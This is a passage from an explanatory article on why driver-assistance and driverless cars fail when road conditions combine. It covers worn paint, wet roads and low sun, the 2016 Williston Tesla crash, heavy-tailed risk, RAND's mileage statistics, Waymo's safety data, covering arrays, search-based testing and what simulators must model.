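The simplest way is for several conditions to use up the same safety margin. The car in the earlier examples has 0.85 m to spare on each side. Suppose a crosswind, a worn line and a slightly wrong camera angle each shift it 0.3 m to the right. Any two of them shift it 0.6 m, which leaves it inside the lane. The third shifts it no more than the others do, but the total is then 0.9 m, which puts the car over the line.

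One condition can also remove the software's backup for another. If the left lane line is worn away, the software can follow the right one, and if a lorry's spray hides the right line, it can follow the left. If both happen at once, it has neither line to follow.

In other cases, one condition changes the meaning of another, as in the stop sign example. A bright, narrow strip along a dry road is usually paint. On a wet road facing the sun, a strip that looks much the same may be a sealed joint reflecting the light, and steering by it would be a mistake.

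### Worn paint, a wet road, low sun and a bend

Ordinary conditions can combine within a couple of seconds on one bend. For example, a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a straight road toward a left-hand bend with a radius of 500 m. The lane paint is half worn away, the road is wet, and the sun is low ahead.

In the camera image, as in the earlier example, good paint is 140 levels brighter than the road, and wear halves that difference far from the car. Suppose that the film of water also halves it, that glare reduces it to 40% of its value, and that the detector needs a difference of at least 25. These figures are invented, but effects like these do roughly multiply.

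| Conditions | Difference between distant line and road | Does the detector find the distant line? |
|---|---|---|
| Good paint, dry road, no glare | 140 | Yes |
| Worn paint only | 70 | Yes |
| Wet road only | 70 | Yes |
| Low sun only | 56 | Yes |
| Worn paint and wet road | 35 | Yes |
| Worn paint and low sun | 28 | Yes |
| Wet road and low sun | 28 | Yes |
| All three | 14 | No |

The detector passes when tested on each condition alone and on each pair, and fails only when all three occur at once. On a real road, the combination of a wet surface and low sun is probably worse than the table shows, because the water can reflect the sun into the lens.

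Close to the car, where wear does not lower the contrast of the remaining paint, the difference is 140 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 28, which is just enough for the detector to find the line. The software can therefore roughly locate the car in its lane, but it cannot detect the markings farther ahead that show the upcoming bend.

The Kalman filter then predicts a straight lane because the road has been straight so far. The nearby detections begin to show the bend, but their confidence is low. With the values used earlier for a doubtful detection, each new image at first moves the estimate only about 4% of the way toward the detected position. A shiny joint in the wet road could cause a larger error. If the detector scores it as a clear line, the filter moves 80% of the way toward it in one step.

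If the filter keeps estimating a straight lane, the car drifts toward the outside of the bend. The bend requires 1.25 m/s² of sideways acceleration, and a car whose torque cap allows 2.5 m/s² has another 1.25 m/s² available for correcting its course. Even at the maximum steering the cap allows, the car stays in its lane only if it starts to steer correctly within about 0.8 seconds of entering the bend. A limit on how fast the torque can build up would shorten that time.

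The driver is the last backup, but the same low sun may dazzle them too. In the worst case, the software never corrects its estimate and the car reaches the line after 29 m, or 1.2 seconds. At 1.14 seconds, the shorter of the two average takeover times given earlier, the car is 4 cm from the line and moving sideways at 1.4 m/s, so a driver who reacts at that moment cannot keep it in the lane.

The car stays in its lane if any one of the four conditions is absent. With good paint, a dry road or the sun behind the car, the difference for the distant line is at least 28, so the detector picks up the bend in time. On a straight road, the detector still loses the distant line, but the old lane estimate remains correct because the road continues as before. A bend does not reduce the contrast, but it makes that estimate unreliable.

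No published test appears to vary these four conditions together, so it is unclear how often real cars fail in this way. In the *OpenLKA* recordings, faded lines often occurred with poor light or bad weather, which suggests that such combinations matter.

### Conditions that arrive together

Road conditions that share a cause coincide far more often than their separate frequencies suggest, just as sensor failures do. Suppose that five conditions are each present on 2% of miles. If they are independent, all five coincide on

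0.02⁵ = 0.0000000032

of miles, or about 3 miles in a billion. A developer might reasonably ignore a situation that rare.

Now suppose that the first condition is recent snowfall. On those miles, there is a 50% chance that slush covers part of the lane line, a 50% chance that road salt has dirtied the windscreen, a 20% chance of low sun, and a 20% chance that a bank of ploughed snow narrows the lane. If the last four are otherwise unrelated, all five coincide on

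0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0002

of miles, or 1 mile in 5,000. That is 62,500 times as often, although each condition is still present on only 2% of miles overall. A fleet that drives a million miles a day would meet the combination on 200 miles every day, instead of on one mile about every ten months.

The rate of 1 in 5,000 is an average over all roads and seasons. After snowfall, the combination occurs on 1 mile in 100. A developer who collects data in a desert city never records it, though a driver in a snowy town may encounter it on the way to work.

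Local habits can have a similar effect. Koopman mentions students who run across a busy road from their buses a few minutes before university classes start. Running pedestrians, stopped buses and heavy traffic might each be spread across the day in a national dataset, but at that place they occur together on a regular schedule.

Correlation can also make a combination rarer. Heavy rain and low sun seldom coincide, because clouds usually hide the sun. A wet road and low sun are more likely to occur together just after rain stops. Developers have to count how often the combination itself occurs in the places where their cars will drive. Even rare combinations can matter, because there are so many of them.

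### Was the Williston crash a four-factor combination?

A fatal crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016 has become a standard example of a rare combination of conditions. A Tesla Model S was heading east on a divided highway at 74 mph (119 km/h), with Autopilot controlling its speed and steering. A lorry coming the other way turned left across its path. Neither the driver nor the car braked, and the car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver.

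*Autonomous Systems*, a software-testing page from the US standards institute NIST, attributes the crash to "a very rare four-factor combination" of a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. NIST uses the crash to argue that developers should test combinations systematically, since long test drives may never include the rare ones.

Part of this account comes from Tesla. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the company said on 30 June 2016 that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against the bright sky. Electrek quotes a fuller version of the statement, in which Tesla used the trailer's height and position to explain why the car went under it. NIST's list therefore mixes possible reasons for the missed detection with reasons why the crash was so severe, though Fortune (2016) suggested at the time that the height might also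 point to a specific weakness in Autopilot.

NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) concludes that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. None of its 13 findings mentions the trailer's colour or the sky.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the road safety regulator's own investigation, explains the design. The camera software classified vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends, so the side of a trailer did not count as a true target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. To avoid unnecessary braking, the system braked only if the camera and radar agreed. A miss by either sensor was therefore enough to prevent braking, so neither served as a backup for the other.

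| Factor in NIST's list | Evidence from the investigations |
|---|---|
| White trailer | No finding about its colour |
| Bright sky | The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem |
| Height of the trailer | The car passed underneath, and its roof took the impact |
| Angle to the car | The camera and radar were built to detect vehicles ahead in the same lane, not vehicles crossing it |

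The sun was behind the car, which rules out glare from ahead but is consistent with Tesla's account. It would have lit the side of the trailer facing the car, and a brightly lit white surface can be hard to distinguish from a bright sky. But the car would probably not have braked for a darker trailer either. When NHTSA tested a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track, neither responded effectively to an artificial vehicle crossing its path.

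A second crash supports this reading. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a crossing trailer at 69 mph in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. Again, neither the car nor the driver braked. The crash happened at 6:17 a.m., 27 minutes before sunrise, so the sky was not brightly lit. Tesla told investigators that the camera software had not tracked the truck consistently, and that the camera and radar data had never matched on an object. The darkness may have caused its own problems, but both crashes involved a crossing truck.

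Under Koopman's definition, the Williston crash still involved an edge case, because the sides of trailers were missing from the data that the camera software relied on. But a research project sponsored by NHTSA had already reported in 2011 that automatic braking could not respond reliably to crossing vehicles. Such crashes are not rare either. The NTSB cites a study of 17 types of crash involving heavy trucks, in which crossing-path crashes at junctions without signals accounted for more than 15% of the total cost.

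Most of the conditions that combined at Williston lay outside the camera image. The truck driver did not give way, and the car's driver was not paying attention. During 37 minutes on Autopilot, the system had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. He had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck. In a later visibility study, NHTSA (2018) found that a driver there could see the whole truck from 293 m away, about 9 seconds at the car's speed.

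Tesla's manual restricted Autopilot to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let the driver in the 2016 fatal Florida crash use it on a road with cross traffic. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the system had "worked as designed", but for limited tasks in a limited range of environments (Claims Journal, *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash*, 2017). The agency gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation.

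NHTSA's track tests exposed the weakness with a single factor, a vehicle crossing the road. If the crash had needed all four of NIST's factors, developers could have found the weakness only by testing that combination or one very like it.

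## Why can't a manufacturer list every combination of conditions?

A manufacturer can't list every combination because there are far too many, and because nobody has a complete list of the conditions to combine. Test driving may not reveal the missing combinations. If there are enough kinds of rare danger, a fleet will miss most of them even in a billion miles, and its average crash rate will be a poor measure of the risk from any single one. A manufacturer may not need the full list, though, if its system can cope with combinations it has never encountered, as human drivers usually do.

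### Counting the combinations

Suppose engineers describe a road scene by 12 conditions: the state of the left line and of the right line, the colour of the pavement, water, snow, the height and direction of the sun, the sharpness of the bend, the slope, the lane width, the traffic, and dirt on the windscreen. If each condition has five levels, the number of combinations is

5¹² = 244,140,625

At one minute per test, one car would need about 464 years to test every combination. A thousand simulators running day and night would finish in under six months. But adding six more conditions would raise the number of combinations to 3.8 trillion, and the same simulators would need more than 7,000 years.

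Five levels are also a crude description. In the Vilnius simulation, two gaps in the line on very similar bends had opposite outcomes, although the gaps differed by about 1 m. Levels spaced 5 m apart would not show that.

The order of events also matters. A car that runs wide when the line fades just before a bend may get round safely when it fades partway through, because the software already has roughly the right curvature. A table of levels would record both cases as "worn line, bend".

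Systematic testing is still possible despite the number of combinations. Some of the 244 million cannot occur, such as a snow-covered road with both lines clearly visible. Many failures probably need only a few conditions at once, and the 12 conditions produce only 27,500 three-way combinations. Each test includes 220 of these, so a well-chosen set of tests (a covering array, which the next section explains) can include them all in a fairly small number of tests. But the tests can only combine conditions that someone has thought to list.

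### Lists without an end

Owner's manuals show how long such a list can get. Honda's *Road Departure Mitigation System Limitations* lists 36 environmental, road and vehicle conditions in which the system may fail to detect lane markings or the road edge, and ten more that concern oncoming vehicles. The system has to find the same lines as one that centres the car, though it does not do so itself. Hyundai, Kia and Volvo print similar lists for their lane systems.

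Many of the conditions on Honda's list also came up in the road tests, including low contrast, low sun, wet roads and old markings left after repairs. Others are less obvious, such as a heavy load in the back, which tilts the car and its camera. The list also includes wiper residue, a windscreen fogged on the inside, tyres of the wrong size and a trailer.

If each of the 36 conditions is either present or absent, there are 2³⁶ combinations, or about 69 billion. The real number is smaller because some conditions overlap. Snowy roads and unpaved roads, for instance, each appear more than once in the list.

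A driver can learn from this list that the system losing track of the lane on a wet road at dusk is a known limitation rather than a fault in their car, and can be ready to steer. But Honda gives no thresholds for terms such as "little contrast" and does not say how often each condition causes a failure. It also lists the conditions one at a time, so the driver cannot tell which are worse together.

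The list also covers much ordinary driving, including night, rain, hills and intersections. A driver who avoided all these conditions would rarely use the system. Since the system probably works on most drives in them, many drivers may learn to ignore the warnings.

As Honda says, its entries are "some examples". Engineers can list only what they have seen or imagined. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations requiring drivers to give way to fighter jets crossing the road. He also mentions parking chairs, which residents put out to reserve a space, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light goes green. Even a complete list for one city would leave out conditions found in others, and it would go out of date as roads and habits changed.

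An incomplete list might be good enough if the rare conditions it leaves out contributed little to the total crash risk.

### The heavy tail

Suppose there are a million kinds of dangerous event, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. Any particular kind is so rare that most drivers will never see it. Together, however, they occur at a rate of

1,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 1/100

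or once every 100 miles. If engineers find and fix a thousand of them, 999,000 remain and the total falls by 0.1%. A distribution like this, in which rare events are so numerous that together they carry much of the risk, has a heavy tail.

In a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles, and the developer tests for a billion miles, which produces about 1,000 surprises.

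| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of the same kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Average number of times each kind occurs in testing | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds that the developer sees | Practically all | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the developer fixes every kind seen | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million miles |

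Before the fixes, the two cars have the same failure rate, but a developer can tell them apart by how often the same kind of surprise repeats. With 100 kinds of surprise, nearly every surprise late in the test is of a kind the developer has already seen, whereas with 100,000 kinds, about 99% of the surprises occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule, uses the share that occur only once to estimate the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind.

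The calculation would require a detailed record of failures and a consistent way to decide when two failures are the same kind. Waymo sorts the crashes in its public data into 11 types, such as intersection crashes and crashes with cyclists, but these are far too broad for the calculation.

Koopman did not claim to have measured the tail. One of his slides has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), his summary of the accompanying paper, says only that a heavy tail "could" make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. By 2026 he was more confident, writing that edge cases are expected to have a heavy tail and that developers will probably not solve the resulting training problem in the foreseeable future.

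His two cases assume that all kinds of surprise are equally common, that every fix works, and that each fix removes only one kind. The first assumption matters a lot. The table below shows the share of surprises a developer would remove by fixing the most common kinds first, if there were a million kinds.

| How common the kinds are | 10 fixes | 1,000 fixes | 100,000 fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each kind is half as common as the one before | 99.9% | Practically all | Practically all |
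| The second is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on | 20% | 52% | 84% |
| All kinds are equally common | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% |

The middle row roughly describes how often different words occur in a language. If surprises on the road follow the same pattern, early fixes remove a large share of them, but after that each doubling of the number of fixes removes only about 5% of the original total. A developer could make fast progress for years and still have many surprises left to fix.

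Risk also depends on severity as well as frequency. Koopman points out that a record of a million American Powerball tickets would probably not include a grand prize, which has odds of 1 in 292 million. Similarly, severe crashes are the most important outcomes and the most likely to be missing from the data.

Manufacturers probably can't assume that every fix will work. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether a Waymo software update had stopped its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had finished installing the update in November 2025. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Stopped school buses are common in the United States, so developers can expect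 at least as much trouble with situations they have recorded only once or twice.

The third assumption, that each fix removes only one kind of surprise, may be too pessimistic. It also matters more than the other assumptions for the reply from generalisation.

### How far would a fleet have to drive?

Driving far enough without a death would show that a car is safe on average, even if nobody knew which combinations of conditions it had met. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far that is, using the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark. Koopman compares the risk of dying on one mile of road to the chance of winning the Powerball grand prize with three tickets.

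Suppose a car is exactly as dangerous as the benchmark. The chance of a death on any one mile is F = 0.0000000109, so the chance of no death is R = 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without a death is Rⁿ. To reject the benchmark rate with 95% confidence, n has to be so large that a car this dangerous would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

Rⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) = −2.996 / −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

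A more dangerous car would be even less likely to drive 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

Because a real fleet will eventually have deaths, they also asked two harder questions.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
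|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million |

Driverless fleets have grown a lot since then. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and the total reached 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, about 50 million miles a quarter, it passed 275 million in July. Baidu (2026) reports more than 390 million autonomous kilometres (about 242 million miles) by the end of October, but does not say how many were driven with a human safety driver.

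Waymo has still not shown that its cars cause fewer deaths. RAND's benchmark of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths. Waymo reports deaths and serious injuries together, and its figures imply about three crashes involving either in 271.3 million miles. The company says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. RAND's benchmark also covers all American roads, whereas Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

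The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common and the difference is large. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its human benchmark. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by IIHS, reports 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police.

Proving a large difference in deaths would also take fewer miles than the 11 billion in the table. If a driverless fleet really had 80% fewer deaths than the RAND benchmark, about 580 million miles would give it an 87% chance of showing that it was safer than the benchmark, even with one or two deaths. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo would reach that distance around the start of 2028. So RAND's argument is getting weaker for a large fleet's average death rate, but only if the old miles still count.

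### What happens when the software changes?

In the RAND formula, every mile counts as a test of the same car. After a software update, the old miles are evidence about the new version only to the extent that it drives the same way. An update can remove one failure and introduce another, and Kalra and Paddock note that verifying a change in performance statistically would take many millions of miles. At 50 million miles a quarter, a single version would need more than 16 months to cover 275 million miles.

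Waymo pools the miles from all its versions. It argues that separating them would leave too few miles per version for a reliable comparison, and that safety researchers often pool data. It evaluates each new version separately before release. Pooled data are reasonable for estimating how many crashes the service has prevented so far, but they are weaker evidence about the version a passenger will ride in next month.

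Old miles still have some value, and so does evidence from before a car goes on the road. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher objects that RAND's method ignores everything about a car except its mileage. He and his colleagues prefer to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already had.

Suppose engineers have good reason to think there is a 90% chance that their car has a tenth of the benchmark death rate, and a 10% chance that it only matches the benchmark. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that it only matches the benchmark falls to 4%. If they had started by giving each possibility a 50% chance, that figure would be 27%. Prior evidence can therefore replace a lot of driving, but most of the confidence then comes from that evidence, which somebody has to check.

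### What a good average can hide

A fleet can have an excellent overall record and still fail every time it meets one rare combination. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for its human benchmark, a reduction of 82%. A combination that a car meets once in 10 million miles and that always causes an injury crash would add 0.1 crashes per million miles, and the reduction would still be 80%.

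Averages also combine places where a car does well with places where it may not. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

Some conditions are missing from the data altogether. Waymo says the cities in its data do not have appreciable snowfall, so its 271.3 million miles provide no direct evidence about the earlier example of slush, salt, low sun and a narrowed lane. That combination occurred on 1 mile in 5,000. A fleet driving on all kinds of roads in all seasons would have to drive about 1.4 trillion miles, nearly half of what Americans drive in a year, to cover 275 million miles in those conditions. If they were ten times as deadly for human drivers as the average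 mile, a tenth of that distance would be enough to show that the fleet matched human drivers, but that is still about 500 times what Waymo had driven by June.

Waymo's difficulty with construction zones is an example of a weakness that a low crash rate did not reveal. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because its software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three of the cars had entered an active closure on US Highway 101, despite an earlier restriction and corrective action after similar incidents in May.

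Waymo says the encounters on Highway 101 caused no collisions or injuries. They therefore would not have appeared in its injury statistics, even if those had covered freeways. The regulator still called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", because people were working in those zones.

### Can a system cope with combinations it has never met?

Human drivers have not seen most combinations either. Waymo equates 270 million miles with more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, or less than 900,000 miles per lifetime. At the RAND benchmark rate, Americans drive about 92 million miles, or roughly 100 lifetimes, for each death. Nobody could drive that safely by memorising combinations, so people must apply what they learned in some situations to others.

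A driving system might do the same. If each condition affects the camera image independently of the others, a network with 12 conditions at five levels each has to learn 60 levels rather than 244 million combinations, so the number of combinations is not an obstacle. The difficulty comes from conditions that interact, such as a wet road and low sun.

The heavy-tail argument could also fail if fixes generalise, because one fix would then remove many related surprises. Suppose the 100,000 kinds in Koopman's case belong to 1,000 families of 100, and fixing one kind fixes its whole family. In a billion miles of testing, each family appears once on average, and the developer sees about 63% of the families. Fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 2.7 million, compared with 1.01 million if each fix covered only one kind. After another billion miles, it would be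 about 7.4 million. Whether a developer can make the system safe by fixing surprises therefore depends heavily on how many related kinds each fix covers.

Koopman agrees that people "muddle through" situations they have never met. He attributes this partly to a good general understanding of the world, and partly to a sense that something is wrong, which leads drivers to reduce the risk while they work out what to do. He doubts that machine learning has either ability to the same degree. A later section covers whether a car can detect situations it can't handle.

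Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week and so regularly meet hard situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. It argues that their crash rate would not be so far below that of human drivers if they could not handle many of these situations. This is good evidence about situations that occur regularly, but weaker evidence about combinations that the fleet has rarely or never met. Waymo's cars can also ask a remote employee for help in unusual situations.

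Of the camera networks described earlier, SCNN failed in deep snow after training only on summer roads, while P2F coped with fog. Larger systems with more varied training data may generalise better than these individual research networks.

A direct test would be to train a network on images of worn paint, wet roads and low sun, but none that combine them, and then test it on the combination. If it did about as well as a network also trained on the combination, and the same held for many combinations chosen at random, that would be strong evidence of generalisation, especially if someone other than the developer chose the combinations.

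Developers could also publish the failure rate from a fleet's first miles in a new city, before any training on local data. A system that generalises should do nearly as well there as in the cities in its training data. As the fleet drives more miles, a smaller share of its failures should be of a new kind.

A fix for one situation should also work in similar situations that were not in the retraining data. Waymo's repeated trouble with construction zones and school buses suggests that its fixes may not have done this, but the public reports do not show whether they worked only in the situations that prompted them or did not work at all.

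## How do developers look for failures they have not thought of?

Developers test planned combinations of known conditions, use software to search a simulator for the worst cases, and check recordings from cars on the road for recurring mistakes. These methods can expose failures that nobody predicted, but not those that depend on a condition missing from all three sources: the test list, the simulator and the recordings. Finding a failure also does not guarantee that it will be fixed.

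### Many combinations in one test

A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of settings for any t of the listed conditions occurs at least once. A small one is easy to build by hand. If each of the four conditions from the earlier bend example has an easy and a difficult setting, there are 16 combinations of all four. The conditions also form six pairs, each with four combinations of settings, so an array with t = 2 has to cover 24 pairs of settings.

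Developers can start with a test in which all four conditions are easy, which covers six of the 24 pairs of settings. They can then add four tests, each with three difficult conditions and a different easy one.

| Test | Paint | Road | Sun | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Dry | High | Straight |
| 2 | Good | Wet | Low | Bend |
| 3 | Worn | Dry | Low | Bend |
| 4 | Worn | Wet | High | Bend |
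| 5 | Worn | Wet | Low | Straight |

Test 1 has good paint and a dry road, test 2 has good paint and a wet road, test 3 has worn paint and a dry road, and tests 4 and 5 have worn paint and a wet road. The tests cover the other five pairs of conditions in the same way. NIST gives this array as rows of zeros and ones, and notes that five tests are the minimum.

The car in the earlier example would pass all five tests, because it leaves its lane only when all four difficult conditions coincide. But in test 5 the detector loses the distant line, and the car stays in its lane only because the road is straight. Engineers would see this warning only if they logged the detector's output as well as the car's position.

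The savings grow quickly with more conditions. The earlier model of a road scene, with 12 conditions at five levels each, has 66 pairs of conditions. Each pair has 25 combinations of settings, which makes 1,650 pairs of settings in total. The model also has 220 triples, each with 125 combinations, which makes 27,500 triples of settings. Each test covers 66 pairs of settings and 220 triples, so an array needs at least 25 tests to cover every pair and at least 125 to cover every triple.

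Known constructions come fairly close to these limits. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) describes one that covers all pairs of six five-level conditions in 25 tests. A tester can extend it to 12 conditions by giving condition 7 the same level as condition 1 in every test, condition 8 the same level as condition 2, and so on. This misses only the pairs in which two linked conditions, such as 1 and 7, have different levels. Twenty more tests cover those pairs, each with conditions 1 to 6 all at one level and conditions 7 to 12 all at another. That makes 45 tests, and a similar step for triples gives 225.

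| What the tests cover | Combinations to cover | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,650 | 25 to 45 |
| All triples | 27,500 | 125 to 225 |
| All six-way combinations | 14.4 million | 15,625 to about 260,000 |
| All 12 conditions together | 244 million | 244 million |

At one minute per test, a single simulator could run all 225 tests in under four hours and cover every triple. The same number of tests chosen at random would miss about 16% of the triples. But even the set that covers every triple can include at most 36% of the four-way combinations, so it could easily miss a failure like the one on the bend.

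In practice, arrays also have to leave out impossible scenes. *ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that does this and uses it to test the planning and control software in Apollo 6, Baidu's open-source driving system. One of the problems found was that the software sometimes could not make a simple right turn.

### Do failures involve at most six conditions?

Covering arrays would be especially useful if each failure depended on only a few conditions. According to NIST, research has shown that all or nearly all software failures involve no more than six factors, so testing all five-way to seven-way combinations can provide high assurance. If the same were true of driving, 260,000 well-chosen tests could find nearly as many failures as 244 million.

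The finding makes sense for conventional software, where a fault typically lies in code that runs only when a few conditions hold. A neural network doesn't have separate code for each situation. It combines thousands of pixel values, so small effects from many of them can add up to a failure.

Suppose that eight minor conditions, such as light haze and a thin film on the windscreen, each reduce the contrast between line and road by a fifth. With the values used earlier, the contrast starts at 140 and the detector needs at least 25. Any seven of the conditions leave a contrast of 29, so the detector still finds the line, but all eight reduce it to 23 and the detector misses the line. A six-way array might not include this eight-way combination. Engineers could still predict the failure if they measured the contrast, since six of the conditions already reduce it to 37.

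The evidence for the six-factor limit comes from other kinds of software, such as servers and databases. In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) write that the strength needed for automated driving "remains an open question". NIST itself calls the testing of systems with neural networks an unsolved problem.

The limit also applies only to conditions that somebody has listed. Suppose a failure needs worn paint, low sun and a fogged windscreen, and the engineers have not thought of fogging. Their simulator will show a clear windscreen in every test, and no array of any strength will find the failure. Road tests might include a fogged windscreen, but only by accident.

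NIST also offers software that measures which t-way combinations an existing set of tests covers. Developers could use the same measure on their training images after labelling the conditions in each one. This would show, for example, that the data contain worn paint and wet roads but rarely both in the same image.

### Planned, guided and random tests

Search-based testing uses the results of earlier tests to choose new ones. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) found it to be the most widely used technique for testing complete driving systems. The software scores each simulated drive by how close it came to an accident, keeps the most dangerous ones, and combines and changes their settings to make new tests.

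Klück and colleagues compared this method with covering arrays and random tests on two prototypes of automatic emergency braking. Each simulated scene had up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians, with speeds and positions based on Euro NCAP's tests. Each search began with 40 random scenes and favoured those with the shortest time to collision, which is the time until two objects would meet if both kept their speed and direction. Each search stopped after five generations, and six searches made up one set of tests.

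The researchers sorted the crashes into five types by whether the car hit the vehicle ahead or the front or side of one of the two pedestrians. The table shows averages over ten sets for the search and random methods.

| Method | Tests per set | Crashes, system 1 | Crash types found, system 1 | Crashes, system 2 | Crash types found, system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering array, all pairs | 978 | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
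| Covering array, all triples | 21,418 | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |
| Search | About 900 to 1,020 | 198 | 2 to 5 | 397 | 3 to 4 |
| Random | 978 | 39 | 2 to 4 | 34 | 3 to 4 |

The search produced far more crashes per test, but many were of the same type. Once the search had found an easy way to make the car hit the first pedestrian, it kept producing similar scenes. The arrays were better at finding different types of crashes. Klück and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other, with search suited to finding failures quickly during development and arrays to the final assessment.

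The array of triples used about 21 times as many tests as any other set, which gave it a large advantage. But on system 1 it produced only two crashes into the vehicle ahead, while the ten search sets together produced five with less than half as many tests.

On system 2, 286 tests in the array of triples ended in a frontal collision with the second pedestrian, while none of about 19,200 search-based and random tests did. The gap is too large to be due to chance. The methods probably generated scenes with a second pedestrian at very different rates, so the arrays' lead may be partly due to how the researchers built the scenes.

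The comparison also did not vary the road or its markings, which matter most for lane centering, and the researchers did not check the simulator against real driving. Both prototypes crashed in about 4% of random tests, but if a mature system failed once in a million scenes, a thousand random tests would almost certainly find no failures.

In a later comparison, Sorokin (2024) found that NSGA-II, a common search algorithm, was no better than random testing at covering the inputs that reveal failures, even after changes to make its tests more varied. Search may therefore be a poor way to map all failures, even if it finds some quickly.

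How well a search works also depends on its score. In the bend example, the car stays in its lane in every combination except one, so a score based on lateral deviation would not show that the search was close to a failure. A score based on the contrast of the distant line would, because the contrast drops with each step toward the failure, from 140 to 70 with worn paint, to 35 when the road is also wet, and to 14 when the sun is also low.

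Researchers have used search to test lane centering, but often under conditions that vary little. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023) describes a contest in which entrants generated roads on which lane centering software (which the contest calls lane keeping assist) might fail. Every road was flat and sunny, with two lanes and grass on both sides. Such tests can find bends that are too sharp for the software, but they can't show whether it fails when lane markings are faint.

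### What must a simulator get right?

A search for the worst result can turn up errors in the simulator as well as weaknesses in the car. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing*, note that the same test can have different outcomes in two simulators, or even when repeated in one. Their method, MultiSim, searches across several simulators. A failure that occurs in all of them is less likely to be a simulator error, unless they all simplify the world in the same way.

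The pattern of wear in lane paint matters as much as the amount. Suppose half the paint has gone, and a wet road and low sun together reduce contrast to a fifth. On a real road with patchy wear, the brightness difference between paint and road is 28 for patches close to the car and 14 farther ahead. The detector finds the nearby line but misses the distant one, so the car steers straight on as the bend begins. A simulator that fades the whole line evenly gives a difference of 14 everywhere. The detector then loses the line completely and the system may warn the driver, so the simulator would show a safe disengagement when the real car would run wide without warning.

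Simulating glare requires an accurate model of the camera as well as the sun. The simulator has to reproduce light scattered inside the lens, the change in exposure, and the point at which pixels reach their maximum value. It also has to reproduce the sun's reflection off water and smooth joints in the road. Adding a white haze over a finished image does none of this, and it leaves the lane line partly visible where a real camera would have recorded only white.

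A simulator that models spray must reproduce how long the lane line stays hidden at a time. Hiding the line in one image out of ten gives the same average as hiding it for two seconds out of every 20. At 20 images per second, a car travelling at 30 m/s moves 1.5 m between images, and the Kalman filter can easily make up for one missing image. In two seconds the car travels 60 m, and if the held curvature is wrong by 0.001 per metre, the car ends up 1.8 m off course.

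Developers can check this by building a digital copy of a real road, then driving the real road and the copy in the same conditions. They should compare the distance at which the detector finds the line, the detector's confidence, and the car's path. They should also repeat the runs, because the cars in the Vilnius tests sometimes passed and sometimes failed on the same stretch.

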